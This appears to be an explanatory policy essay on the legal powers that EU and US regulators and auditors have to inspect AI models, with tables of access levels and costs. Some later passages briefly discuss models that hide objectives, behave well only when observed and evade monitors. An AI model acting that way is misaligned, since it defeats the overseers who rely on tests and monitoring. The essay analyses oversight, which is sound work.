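The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission two main powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under *Article 91*, it can request the documentation that providers must draw up and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. It can fine a provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If the Commission asked about all evaluations run in March and the provider mentioned only one of five, the provider would risk a fine, but the Commission would still have to discover the other four.

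Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office test a model when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

*Article 92* does not mention the weights, but *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026, does. The access that the Commission requests may include:

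- the weights and the source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it
- any access that the provider's own employees have

The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission cannot demand all of this every time. It can also order the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This helps keep test questions secret, although the Commission would need a way to confirm that the logging had stopped.

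According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but enforcement began only on 2 August 2026.

Neither article gives officials a right to enter a provider's offices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, adds that right for most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. AI Office staff can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question employees and seal rooms during an inspection, though a national court may have to approve the visit. They can also order the company to preserve data that it has not already deleted.

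If a company keeps its servers and records in California, inspectors would find little in Dublin. The AI Office could still order the company to provide access and explanations, and impose daily penalties if the company refused a formal request for information.

### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how providers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code is voluntary. A company that signs it agrees to have independent outsiders evaluate its riskiest models.

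According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the terms in *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the model is already proven comparably safe, or if the signatory cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Otherwise, the signatory must give evaluators adequate access, which may include activations, logits, chains of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safety measures. The evaluators need relevant expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules.

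These examples go well beyond black-box access, but they are only examples. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. A provider could therefore offer much less and argue that it was appropriate, and the evaluators would have no legal power of their own to insist on more.

### Logs that the law requires

The AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under *Article 12*, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify risks or substantial changes. For remote biometric identification, the log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Organisations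 that use high-risk systems must keep the logs for at least six months, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping*.

National authorities can inspect more than the logs. *Article 74*, also in the European Commission's edition, gives them full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and test data, where they need these for their work. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have failed or proved insufficient.

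The Digital Omnibus postponed the logging rules to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Article 12 does not require a hash chain, a signature or a second writer, so a company could comply with a log that outsiders cannot check. The article would not have covered the 3 March evaluation, because that was an internal test of a general-purpose model.

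### American laws and voluntary agreements

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new model, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They can redact trade secrets from what they publish, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

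SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A provider that invented the figure of 998 refusals could therefore be breaking the law. But SB 53 does not require an outside audit or give auditors a right to inspect anything, so a false figure might never be discovered. The law does protect employees who report certain dangers, and such a report may be the most likely way for the state to learn of a false figure.

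New York's RAISE Act, like California's SB 53, does not require an outside audit. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Under the agreed version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

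| Law | Publish | Keep or report | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A summary of the training data | Technical documentation | The Commission can demand information and test the model |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An entry in an EU database, for most listed uses | Automatic logs | National authorities can see documentation, data and sometimes source code |
| SB 53 | A safety framework and a report on each model | Unredacted texts for five years, and incident reports | No right for auditors |
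| RAISE Act | A safety framework | Incident reports | No right for auditors |

Government testers in the United States get access to models through agreements with developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has since replaced the institute. Companies also voluntarily give access to Britain's AI Security Institute and to private evaluators such as METR.

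Brundage and colleagues observe that the public can rarely see the terms of agreements between developers and evaluators, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the evaluators' work. These agreements can give evaluators more access than American law does, since they can cover an unreleased model. But a company that dislikes the results can decline to renew the agreement.

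### How much access does each level of assurance need?

Auditors with very different access can report their findings with equal confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels that would show readers how much each auditor had to take on trust.

| Level | Access the auditor needs | What the auditor still assumes | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on and off; logits and chains of thought; a few internal documents | The company's statements are true | $300,000–600,000 |
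| 2, moderate | Grey-box access; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; staff interviews | The areas sampled are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
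| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; hardware checks; short-notice inspections by several teams | Nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and, in the near term, level 2 for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 later that year, if significant investment began soon.

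In the 3 March case, a level 1 auditor could test the model but would largely have to trust the company's figure of 998. A level 2 auditor could repeat a sample of the company's internal evaluations to check that they went as described. A level 3 auditor would compare the company's computing use with its declared work, a check designed to expose undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. A second evaluation of 1,000 requests uses so little computing that this check could easily miss it. Only level 4 is designed to detect even relatively small hidden jobs.

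The Commission's new powers could provide level 3 access to a model for a single evaluation, but level 3 also requires years of monitoring and access to the rest of the company. SB 53 does not guarantee auditors even the access needed for level 1.

### Do governments want claims that tests cannot support?

Seth and Sankarapu argued in May 2026 that governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and will not escape human control, while most outside evaluators can only test its behaviour. For each law or guideline, they check whether the required evidence seems to require more access than independent evaluators routinely get. If it does, they call the difference an *audit gap*.

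Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents. They judged that better access arrangements could close the gap in the EU's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models. They rated California's SB 53 worse, because the access needed to check claims about catastrophic risk is not yet widely used. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required third-party safety assessments, but the governor vetoed it. They write that SB 53 kept the claims and dropped the "teeth", which is a little too strong, since SB 53 has its own penalties.

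Behavioural tests are weak evidence here because a model with a hidden objective could pass them all. If an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the model would pass every test whether or not it had one, the chance remains 5% however many tests it passes. If the auditor instead uses a tool that examines the model's internals, and the tool misses 5% of models with hidden objectives and wrongly flags 1% of the others, a clean result would reduce the chance to about 0.3%.

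The argument relies on demanding claims that the laws may not contain. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they handle catastrophic risk, not to prove that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a company can comply without anyone being able to verify its claims, and that their ratings depend partly on judgment. They checked only four of the 21 documents against the original legal text. The Commission's July regulation has narrowed the gap in Europe by providing a way to obtain the weights.

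A stronger objection is that regulators can make a sound decision without proof. They can rely on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The evidence for a model that might have a hidden objective could include tests showing that it cannot help build a weapon even with its safeguards off, documents showing what it can access, and monitoring of its actions. If the company can also withdraw the model quickly, a hidden objective may matter much less.

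Continuing review strengthens this case. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse when these change materially. They propose monitoring behaviour automatically, reviewing major releases as they happen, and examining slower-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year. If the provider in the 3 March case updated its model on 4 March, the old result would not count until someone had reviewed the change.

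Seth and Sankarapu reply that aviation regulators can rely on safety cases partly because engineers understand fairly well how aircraft fail, and that AI failures are not yet understood as well. Continuing review keeps the evidence up to date but only adds more of the same kind. If a model behaves well whenever it might be observed, another year of good behaviour provides little evidence about its objectives.

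The objection holds for many decisions, because a regulator can reasonably allow a model without knowing whether it has a hidden objective, if people can monitor and stop it. This reasoning weakens as models get better at evading monitors or doing irreversible harm before anyone notices. The regulator also should not tell the public that the model has no hidden objectives, since the objection does not support that claim. Seth and Sankarapu's most modest proposal, that laws should state what behavioural tests can and cannot establish, therefore seems right.

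They also propose a voluntary trial in which evaluators check a provider's internal evidence inside an enclave against preset thresholds, and publish the outcome even if the check fails. They thought models with more than 405 billion parameters were still too large for some of this work. Pour Demain's enclave test of GLM-5.1, a larger model, suggests that size is becoming less of an obstacle. It is still uncertain whether the evidence would reveal a hidden objective.

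### What providers ask for in return

Providers that open their systems to auditors usually want protection against leaks. Brundage and colleagues describe several measures from other industries. Auditors can sign nondisclosure agreements, use devices that the company monitors, or work in a *clean room*, an isolated place or computer system for studying sensitive material. In company mergers, a *clean team* reads confidential files but stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An audit can also be split so that each person sees only one part.

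A nondisclosure agreement can stop auditors from telling the public what is missing, unless it lets them describe the redactions. Auditors who have to work on the company's premises have less time to read, as the investigators at OpenAI found, and the company may be able to see which files interest them.

Dividing the work among auditors can hide the mismatches they are looking for. If one auditor reads the 1,000 transcripts and another reads the server logs, which show 1,200 requests, neither would notice the 200 missing transcripts unless someone compared the totals. A lead auditor allowed to see summaries from both could catch the mismatch without reading all the sensitive material.

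Rules on independence can also exclude experienced evaluators, many of whom have worked under contract for AI providers. When the Commission appoints an expert, it considers any such contracts from at least the previous 12 months. This is sensible, but it may count against them. Also to protect independence, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it.

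In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the Commission can overrule a provider's claim of confidentiality. It can require the provider to justify each claim and briefly describe every passage it redacts. If the provider does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. Even when a claim is justified, the Commission can overrule it if there is an overriding interest in disclosure, after giving the provider a week to object.
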